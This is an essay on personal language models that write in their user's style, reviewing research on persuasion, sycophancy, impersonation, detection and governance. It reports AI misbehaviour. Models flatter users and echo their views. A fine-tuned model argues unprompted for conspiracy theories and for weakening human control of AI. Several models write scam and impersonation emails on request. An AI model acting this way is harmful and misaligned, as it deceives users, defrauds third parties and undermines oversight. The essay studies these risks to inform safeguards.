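Most experiments on personalised persuasion give a model facts about people's demographics or opinions. This differs from idiolect matching, because a model given a user's age and politics can still write in a style unlike the user's. But these experiments help to show how much of a chatbot's influence depends on personalisation of any kind.

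Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people each debate either another person or GPT-4 in short online debates, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without it.

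The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with the information than without it. Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim in their *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. They now estimate that the information raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment is compatible with a large benefit from personalisation or with none.

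Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Personalisation moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive.

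The extra facts were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A model that gives Maya a long list of plausible reasons may therefore be a greater risk to her than one that only sounds like her.

Personalisation can reduce a model's influence. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about an imaginary city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, but an assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated them. Some versions of the assistant related their arguments to the participant's job or hobbies, and some added praise and emojis.

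The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only personal examples or only warmth weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but adding both restored it to roughly the original level. People's decisions hardly differed between versions. In each version, 54% to 60% of the participants who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. Without the plain version for comparison, the researchers might have credited personalisation with influence the assistant had without it.

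### Agreement in a familiar voice

A model trained on Maya's archive may also be more likely to agree with her. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants that remember their users, includes three forms of it: accepting a user's factual mistake, confirming a memory the assistant has no record of, and always taking the user's side in a moral dispute. If Maya asks whether Tom is being unreasonable, a model trained on her complaints about clients may just repeat her opinion.

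Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. Excessive agreement increased most when a model had a memory profile (a stored summary of the user), with a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models reflected users' viewpoints more closely only when they could infer those viewpoints from the conversations.

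Some models became more agreeable even when the added context was invented and unrelated to the user. A rise in agreement therefore does not prove that a model has learned what Maya thinks. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the two explanations by giving models profiles that match the user or do not. Maya could run a similar test by having Priya tell Maya's model her own opinions. If the model agreed with Priya as readily as with Maya, the problem would be general agreeableness.

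It is unclear whether flattery changes people's minds. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a model about the merits of feminism. Nearly all the conversations involved some social sycophancy, which affected how people experienced them but was not associated with a change in opinion. In an earlier experiment, *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), people who used a deliberately sycophantic model trusted it less afterwards and followed it less often than people who used an ordinary one.

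Sycophancy may put users off only if they notice it. *Do language models accommodate their users?* cites research in which people who failed to notice sycophancy often relied too much on unhelpful answers. Sycophancy may be harder to notice when a model writes in the user's own style, but nobody has tested this.

### Drafts that suggest an opinion

A writing assistant can influence its user without giving any advice. In a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way.

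The assistant did not imitate the participants, so the study did not test whether a matched style would strengthen this effect. It might, since style-matched suggestions in *Who Owns the Text?* gave writers a stronger sense of ownership. Suppose Maya's model drafts "hi tom. right, so rush jobs are fine if you pay 30% more." She has never offered that to anyone, but it sounds like her and she is busy, so she sends it. A month later she may think of the rush fee as her own policy.

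A researcher could test this by adding the same new opinion to drafts written in neutral and matched styles. Participants would state their views beforehand, edit and approve a draft, and state their views again some weeks later. The delay matters because persuasion often fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the average effect of a conversation with an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again. A writing assistant might have a more lasting effect, since Maya would see its suggestions every day.

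### Persuasion that nobody asked for

A model may start trying to persuade people even if its developer did not intend it to. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned it on about 1,000 arguments about harmless topics, after removing the ones that used false claims. They then gave it new claims and told it to respond to a simulated user who doubted each one, without telling it to persuade them. A judging model recorded whether each reply tried to convince the user of the claim.

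| Type of claim | Attempts before training | Attempts after training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial opinions | 78% | 77% |

In one case, the simulated user said kidnapping and torture were wrong, and the fine-tuned model replied that they might sometimes be necessary. Chang and colleagues also tried strengthening traits such as sycophancy inside the model without fine-tuning it, but this did not reliably increase its attempts to persuade.

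Part of the increase may come from the format of the training data. Each example was a claim followed by an argument about it, so the model may have learned to respond to any claim by arguing. A comparison model trained on neutral discussions of the same claims would have helped test this. The study also covers only one small model, and it counts attempts to persuade, whether or not they would have worked on a real person.

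Even so, the result is relevant to personal models, because many people's work emails contain a lot of persuasion. Maya pitches for commissions and defends her fees. If training on those emails teaches her model to argue, it may give her arguments when she wants information. This would be in addition to any change in its values.

Chang and colleagues read Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act as banning systems that manipulate people unintentionally as well as systems built to do so. The Act does refer to a system's effect as well as its objective, but the ban applies only to subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. It is debatable whether a style that nobody chose for its influence would count as such a technique. Counting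 a model's attempts to persuade simulated users cannot show that the style meets the other conditions, so a developer or regulator would need evidence about real decisions.

### The case for a familiar style

A model can still have good reason to use its user's language. Kantharuban and colleagues point out that users and models can misunderstand each other when they have little common ground in language. If Maya calls her first pencil sketches "roughs", a model that does too saves her from working out what "preliminary compositions" are.

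Brandt and Wang cite earlier studies in which tasks felt less demanding when chatbots matched their language to the user's. Other studies found that such chatbots seemed more trustworthy, especially to users with a considerate way of talking. Making tasks feel easier clearly helps users, but the extra trust helps them only if it is warranted.

A familiar style does not always make a model easier to understand. When Basoah and colleagues asked participants to explain which model they preferred, 15.6% of the comments from speakers of African American English praised the standard English version as easy to understand, compared with 2.6% for the version in their own sociolect.

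Users sometimes ask for a particular style. In a real conversation from *Generative Confidants* (2026), a user asked, "Can you talk more conversationally?", and the chatbot did. Participants in the study said that a chatbot's ability to follow such instructions helped them trust it. That trust is partly justified, but following instructions about style doesn't show that a chatbot's advice is good.

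Users who can see the style setting can turn it off. Maya, for example, could ask for the rush-fee advice again in plain prose and check whether it still convinces her. This protects her only if she does it, and participants in Rahman and colleagues' study changed their rankings even though they noticed the personalisation.

Teaching people how models work may help them resist persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who acted out a language model's training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI afterwards, though the result only just reached statistical significance. Self-rated knowledge is a different measure, and in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more likely to follow the assistant.

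An unfamiliar style can make people more careful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested several chatbot styles on community health workers, with both correct and incorrect advice. One worker who already knew an answer said that "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared." So Maya might want a model that talks like her about scheduling but switches to plain prose for contracts and tax.

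### An experiment with right and wrong advice

Researchers have to include wrong advice in their experiments to distinguish better understanding from unearned trust. If all the advice were good, any increase in trust would look like an improvement. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) analysed a chatbot's right and wrong answers separately and found that trusting the chatbot made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

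In a test of matched style, each participant would first supply enough writing to train a model. The researchers would write short pieces of advice on questions with known answers, half of them correct and half wrong. The model would rewrite half of the correct pieces and half of the wrong ones in the participant's style, and someone would check that the facts and reasons had not changed. Participants would see one version of each piece and decide whether to accept the advice.

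Suppose the results were as follows. The figures are invented.

| | Neutral style | Matched style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 30% | 45% |
| Gap | 40 points | 35 points |

People trust advice more when it matches their style, but the gap between their trust in good advice and their trust in bad advice has narrowed from 40 points to 35. They have become more willing to accept advice in general and slightly worse at telling good advice from bad.

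Whether this leaves them better off depends on how often the adviser is right. Call that share q, and count a decision as good if the person accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice. With the neutral style, 70% of decisions are good whatever the value of q. With the matched style, the share is

0.80q + 0.55(1 − q)

When the adviser is right 60% of the time (q = 0.6), users make good decisions 70% of the time with or without the matched style. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the matched style raises the share of good decisions to 77.5%. If it is right half the time, the share falls to 67.5%. These figures treat following wrong advice and ignoring correct advice as equally bad. If following wrong advice is six times as bad, the matched style helps only when the adviser is right more than 90% of the time. The same style could therefore help users choose a font but harm them when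 they decide whether to sign a contract, because wrong advice about a contract can do more damage.

The experiment should focus on how often people accept wrong advice. With about 160 independent decisions in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 30% to 45%. Detecting the 5-point change in the gap with the same probability would take about 2,600 decisions in each of the four groups.

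Two additions would help to explain a rise in acceptance. Participants could restate each piece of advice in their own words before deciding, which would show whether they understood the matched version better. Some could also receive advice in another participant's style. If Maya accepts wrong advice just as often when it sounds like Priya, the cause is probably a casual tone rather than Maya's idiolect.

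The researchers should also tell some participants that the style imitates theirs, and let them turn it off. If the imitation no longer leads these informed participants to accept more wrong advice, it was influencing the others in a way they would correct for if they knew about it, which is good evidence that it was bypassing their judgement. If the informed participants still accept more wrong advice, telling users about the imitation is not enough to protect them.

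Finally, some participants should learn after each decision whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant went on to persuade them 67% of the time, and the always-wrong one 21%. When they did not, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two assistants were equally persuasive. Maya will learn within days whether Tom accepts a rush fee, but she may never learn whether a different reply would have brought her more work.

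## Protecting other people from a model that writes as its user

Maya can switch off her own model if she does not trust it, but Tom and Priya cannot switch off a model that writes as Maya. Such a model could harm them in two ways. Somebody could train it on Maya's emails without her consent and use it to write to Tom in her name. Maya could also use her own model, working as intended, to cheat Tom or lie about Priya. These problems need different safeguards, because proof that an email came from Maya does not help Priya if the email contains lies about her.

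### Impersonation on a laptop

Jamie Starbuck had to copy his wife's semicolons by hand to impersonate her in writing. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) argue in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* that fine-tuning has made this kind of deception cheap enough to use against ordinary people. A model can learn to imitate someone convincingly from fewer than 100 emails, and training takes a few hours on a graphics card that cost about $1,200 at the time. A laptop could then write a 200-word email in about 20 seconds, or 4,320 a day.

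To illustrate the danger, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on the emails of two people in the Enron archive and asked for messages that could hurt someone. In one, "Kay" confesses to stealing from a friend's wallet, "because I'm a thief". In another, she asks for money to replace a broken phone and says she can only afford a beeper. A bully could use the confession, and a scammer could use the request for money. Either email would harm both the person who receives it and the person whose voice it imitates.

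Criminals may also have better training material than researchers do. Researchers keep using the Enron emails because few other large email collections are legal to use, whereas criminals could also train on stolen email, such as the private correspondence that hackers took from Sony Pictures and released.

Iofinova and colleagues accept that more research is needed to measure how much personalisation adds to such attacks. People already fall for scams written in generic prose. But the danger is plausible, because in the Panza test, people who knew the supposed sender were only slightly more suspicious of imitations from a model trained on 75 emails than of genuine emails.

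#### Why local models are hard to audit

A company that hosts a chatbot can check what people ask it to do, refuse some requests and close accounts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban impersonation, fraud and scams. They also ban using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Their examples of a likeness are photorealistic images and voices, and they do not mention writing style, but the general ban on impersonation would cover a fake email from Maya. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy prohibited impersonating real entities "without consent or legal right", which did not rule out a model that writes as a consenting user.

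These rules are almost impossible to enforce on a model that runs on the impersonator's own computer. The company that released the model never sees the requests and cannot recall downloaded copies. Iofinova and colleagues suggest putting a slightly different hidden mark in the weights of every downloaded copy, so that investigators could trace an unauthorised copy to its source. That would help an investigator who has the model, but not Tom, who has only an email.

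Training a model to refuse harmful requests is difficult too, because the requests can look ordinary. In early 2025, Iofinova and colleagues asked five models to write an angry resignation, a confession of theft, a message promoting an unfamiliar online shop and a plea for an urgent loan. Four of the models wrote every message, though ChatGPT first asked the user to confirm that the resignation should be angry. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not write the resignation or the confession. It recognised the loan request as a scam, but replaced the suspicious link with a request for a bank transfer.

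All five models are old, and newer ones may do better on the obvious scam. The resignation email is a harder case because some people do want to resign angrily. It is harmful only if somebody else sends it, and the request doesn't show who will.

The law also had gaps when Iofinova and colleagues surveyed it in early 2025. The European Union's AI Act defines deepfakes as images, audio or video, which leaves out text. It requires telling readers that a text is AI-generated only if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it doesn't cover a private email to Tom. A California law protected people's voices and images from AI replicas but not their writing styles. An impersonator who took Tom's money would still be committing fraud, but it was less clear what claim Maya would have over the use of her style.

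### What a detector could tell Tom

Tom might run a suspicious email through software that detects AI writing. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested how well such software detects text from fine-tuned models. They collected 11,000 human-written posts from X on 11 controversial topics, such as Brexit and abortion. The posts all dated from before March 2022, to limit the risk of including AI text. They then generated about half a million posts on the same topics with four models, before and after fine-tuning them on up to 2,000 other people's posts. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model.

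The table shows how often detectors correctly classified posts as human or AI when the AI posts came from GPT-4o. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on posts from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The first row is an ideal case, because an impersonator is unlikely to share a private model with the people trying to detect its output. A classifier trained on posts from ordinary GPT-4o scored only 50.5% on posts from the fine-tuned version. No ready-made detector scored above 61% on any fine-tuned model. The human readers were 250 people recruited online, and their results make it unlikely that fine-tuning left obvious oddities that the software missed.

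Even 71.6% would be of little use to Tom. Suppose that one in every 1,000 emails he receives in Maya's name is fake, and that the detector is right 71.6% of the time about genuine and fake emails alike. For every 1,000 emails, it would wrongly flag

999 × 0.284 ≈ 284

genuine ones, which works out at about 400 false alarms for every fake it caught.

Dawkins and colleagues trained their models on many people's posts, so their study does not measure how easily an imitation of one person could be detected. The posts were also short, and detectors usually do better with longer texts. A program that compares an email with Maya's known writing is a more useful check, but it too needs more text than one short email provides.

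Detection software also becomes less informative if Maya sends Tom emails drafted by her own model, because the software can correctly identify an email as AI-written and Tom still won't know whether she approved it.

### A faithful model with a harmful principal

Even if nobody has stolen anything, Maya might want her model to tell Tom, falsely, that Priya lost the scans. A human assistant might refuse to write the lie, but a model that perfectly reproduced Maya's values would write it. Priya therefore has less protection the more closely the model matches Maya's values.

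Branwen argues in *Guardian Angels* that protecting other people from the model is not the developer's business: "the principal's ethics are not the GA-developer's problem" (the principal is the user, and GA stands for guardian angel). One of his core principles is "mental sovereignty", which means that a personal model must not steer its user in any way that does not come from the user. He accepts that a company's written constitution or terms of service may have a place in widely deployed superintelligent systems, but he does not want them to influence a personal model. The model must also be able to say whatever its user would say, including rude or heretical things.

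If a company edits Maya's twin to protect its own reputation, the twin becomes a worse copy of her, and she can no longer be sure whose interests it serves. A company that could adjust millions of people's private advisers would also have great influence over what they think.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, argue for limits. They think a user should be free to have a rude or sarcastic model but not a racist or extremist one, and they divide responsibility for the limits into three tiers:

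| Tier | What it covers | Who decides or enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| One | Output that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence | The company that provides the model must block it |
| Two | Further restrictions or requirements, such as presenting several views on a contentious topic | The model's provider or the company whose app uses it |
| Three | Everything else the user wants | The user |

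A lower tier cannot override a higher one. If the model's provider blocks advice on making bombs, neither an app nor a user can personalise the model to give it.

The later version, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), keeps this structure and relates it to political philosophy. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, would permit personalisation that does not harm others. The paper gives the example of a user who adapts a model to produce misogynistic comments at scale, or to argue against women's rights on the user's behalf.

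The two positions are compatible in many cases. A developer could leave Maya's opinions alone and still stop her model from defrauding Tom, because that limit applies only to what the model does to him. The positions conflict more over Tier Two, which would let a company permit only centrist political positions. Branwen's objection is strong there, because the harm principle gives little support for restricting lawful opinions in private, far less than it gives for preventing a lie that loses Priya a client.

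Both versions of the framework treat style as one of the safest things to personalise. Kirk and colleagues list it among the features that users could control completely because it creates few risks for others. That is reasonable when a model writes to Maya, since how it talks to her makes little difference to Tom, but much less so when it writes as Maya, because her style persuades Tom that an email came from her. A better rule would let users choose any style for text addressed to them, and require consent before a model sends text in a real person's style to somebody else.

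Enforcement is harder still, because the framework relies on a model's provider to block illegal output, and a provider that has released the weights cannot control how people use them. A user running the model locally could in practice ignore the first two tiers.

### Whether individuals' emulations could be trusted with power

Protecting other people matters more when the user is powerful. Branwen wants to start with customers such as chief executives, and he also suggests guardian angels for politicians and military officials. He expects armed forces to use ever faster AI despite any objections, and thinks emulations of officials would supervise it better than tired humans who approve everything. This could be an improvement if the officials are decent, but it would also give a reckless official a staff of emulations that never objected.

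Commenters on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* raised this problem with Wyeth. One described meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and argued that an AI perfectly aligned with such a person would be as dangerous as a rogue machine. *3. Uploading* makes the more general point that uploads would not be aligned with humanity because humans are not aligned with each other.

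Wyeth replied that the risk is much smaller than the one from unaligned AI. He would emulate more than ten people once the technology had been well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some emulations turned out to be evil, the others would have to "band together and enforce norms, exactly like we do now."

Another commenter doubted that norms would hold, arguing that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history and that uploading would allow larger ones than ever before. Owners could also mistreat emulations on private servers without anyone knowing, and the emulations would have no way to rebel. Wyeth thought it unfair to demand a complete plan so early, and expected people to work hard on one if uploading became practical.

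Wyeth made a larger concession to a commenter who feared what people might do with the resources of whole galaxies. He said good governance could prevent the worst outcomes, but admitted that humanity's record is poor, since it has factory farms despite its laws against animal cruelty. He suggested carefully choosing the first people to upload. The commenter replied that any group chosen for its philosophical competence would be unrepresentative, so many people would oppose it.

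Wyeth's answer works best when many emulations have similar amounts of power and can see what the others are doing. Private servers would hide what emulations do, and a product for chief executives would make power unequal from the start. Today's personal models are far weaker than the emulations in this debate, but when they run locally, outsiders already have trouble inspecting them, whether they are helping their owners harass someone or impersonating a stranger.

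### Consent, disclosure and signatures

Before training a personal model, a company could ask for proof that the user wrote the samples. Maya might sign in to the account that sent the emails and write a few paragraphs on the spot for comparison. This would stop a stranger from uploading a stolen archive to that company, but not from training a model at home. An abusive partner who knows Maya's password might also pass part of the check.

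Consent also involves more than one person's agreement. Maya's archive includes messages from Tom, who has not agreed to anything. Dead people cannot consent, yet companies already sell chatbots that imitate a customer's late parent. Branwen imagines a "Congress GA" that learns to imitate every member of the US Congress and simulates their debates within minutes. He also imagines the members' own official twins holding an emergency debate at night, and each member could at least consent to that version. A strict consent rule would prohibit the unofficial simulation, but also obvious parody such as DeepDrumpf, a 2016 Twitter bot that imitated Donald Trump. Requiring consent only when the imitation could deceive someone would make more sense.

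Disclosure keeps Tom from being misled when the user is honest. If Maya's message included a line such as "my model wrote this and i haven't checked it", Tom would know not to rely on a promise in it until she confirmed it. An impersonator would leave the line out. Disclosure also doesn't correct false content, so a label on the email that blames Priya would do little to help her.

A digital signature gives Tom better evidence that an email came from Maya. Maya's computer uses a secret key to produce a code that depends on the exact text, and Tom's software checks the code with a matching public key. If a stranger writes the email, or anyone changes a word after Maya signs it, the check fails. This works however well the stranger imitates Maya's writing, which makes it the strongest technical protection against outsiders.

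Iofinova and colleagues support wider use of signatures but point out two weaknesses. People have been slow to adopt them, so Tom cannot treat every unsigned email as fake. An acquaintance with access to Maya's laptop may also be able to sign messages as her. There is a third weakness if Maya's own model can use her key, because a valid signature then no longer shows that she read the email. She could give the model a separate key so that Tom can tell her approved messages from automatic ones, though neither signature would show that what the email says is true.

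### Storage, approval and repeated tests

An impersonator who steals an adapter doesn't have to train one. Adapters are easy to steal because the files are small. If Maya's adapter covers 224 matrices the size of the one in the earlier example, with 131,072 added weights each and two bytes per weight, the file is about 59 megabytes. It might contain her clients' names as well as her style.

Encryption and strict access controls reduce this risk. Branwen expects twins to run on dedicated, tamper-proof servers, with encrypted connections and a way for users to check what software the server is running. He considers home computers too exposed to thieves and relatives. But a server that hides Maya's twin from its host would also hide a scammer's twin, so a company offering this much privacy has to rely on checks before training and on complaints from victims.

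Deleting an adapter prevents further use of that copy but does not remove backups, stolen copies or emails the model has already sent. Anyone who still has Maya's archive can also train a new adapter. Deletion is harder if training has changed the whole model, as dynamic evaluation traditionally does, because the company would have to delete Maya's entire version of the model instead of a separate file.

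Requiring approval before a model sends anything would protect Tom from many accidental harms. Maya could let her model confirm meeting times by itself but ask to see any email that mentions money, makes a new promise, goes to a stranger or makes a claim about a third person. That last rule would have stopped the accidental lie about Priya if Maya read the draft carefully. OpenAI already prohibits automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as employment, housing and credit. Branwen warns that people who have to approve too much stop paying attention, so approval works best when the model asks rarely and about things that matter.

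Requiring Maya's approval doesn't protect other people if she wants to send the lie. A limit on how many messages a person can send would slow down someone trying to harass or defraud hundreds of people, but would hardly hinder a bully who only needs to send one. Email services could apply this limit even to text from a local model, because the messages still pass through their servers.

Personal training can also damage a model's safeguards by accident. Iofinova and colleagues worry that this could happen when an untrained person fine-tunes a model to copy someone's style. A developer should therefore repeat the same safety tests after every update, with requests to threaten Tom, lie about Priya or reveal another client's fee. The tests should use realistic emails and system prompts, since some bad behaviour appears only in contexts that resemble the training data.

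Passing such tests is limited evidence. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests like these. Its chance of passing 300 independent tests is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a perfect score makes a failure rate above 1% unlikely but says little about lower rates. If the model handled 50 such requests a day, a 1% rate would still mean a harmful email every two days. A model that learns after every message also changes too often for 300 tests each time. The developer could save up its updates, test them together overnight, and go back to the previous version if the new one fails.

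A model may also fail because it has copied its user accurately. If Maya's old emails are full of lies about Priya, a model that tells new ones has learned what the training rewarded. A developer who follows Branwen's principle would consider that a success, so somebody has to decide before the tests begin whether Priya's interests count.
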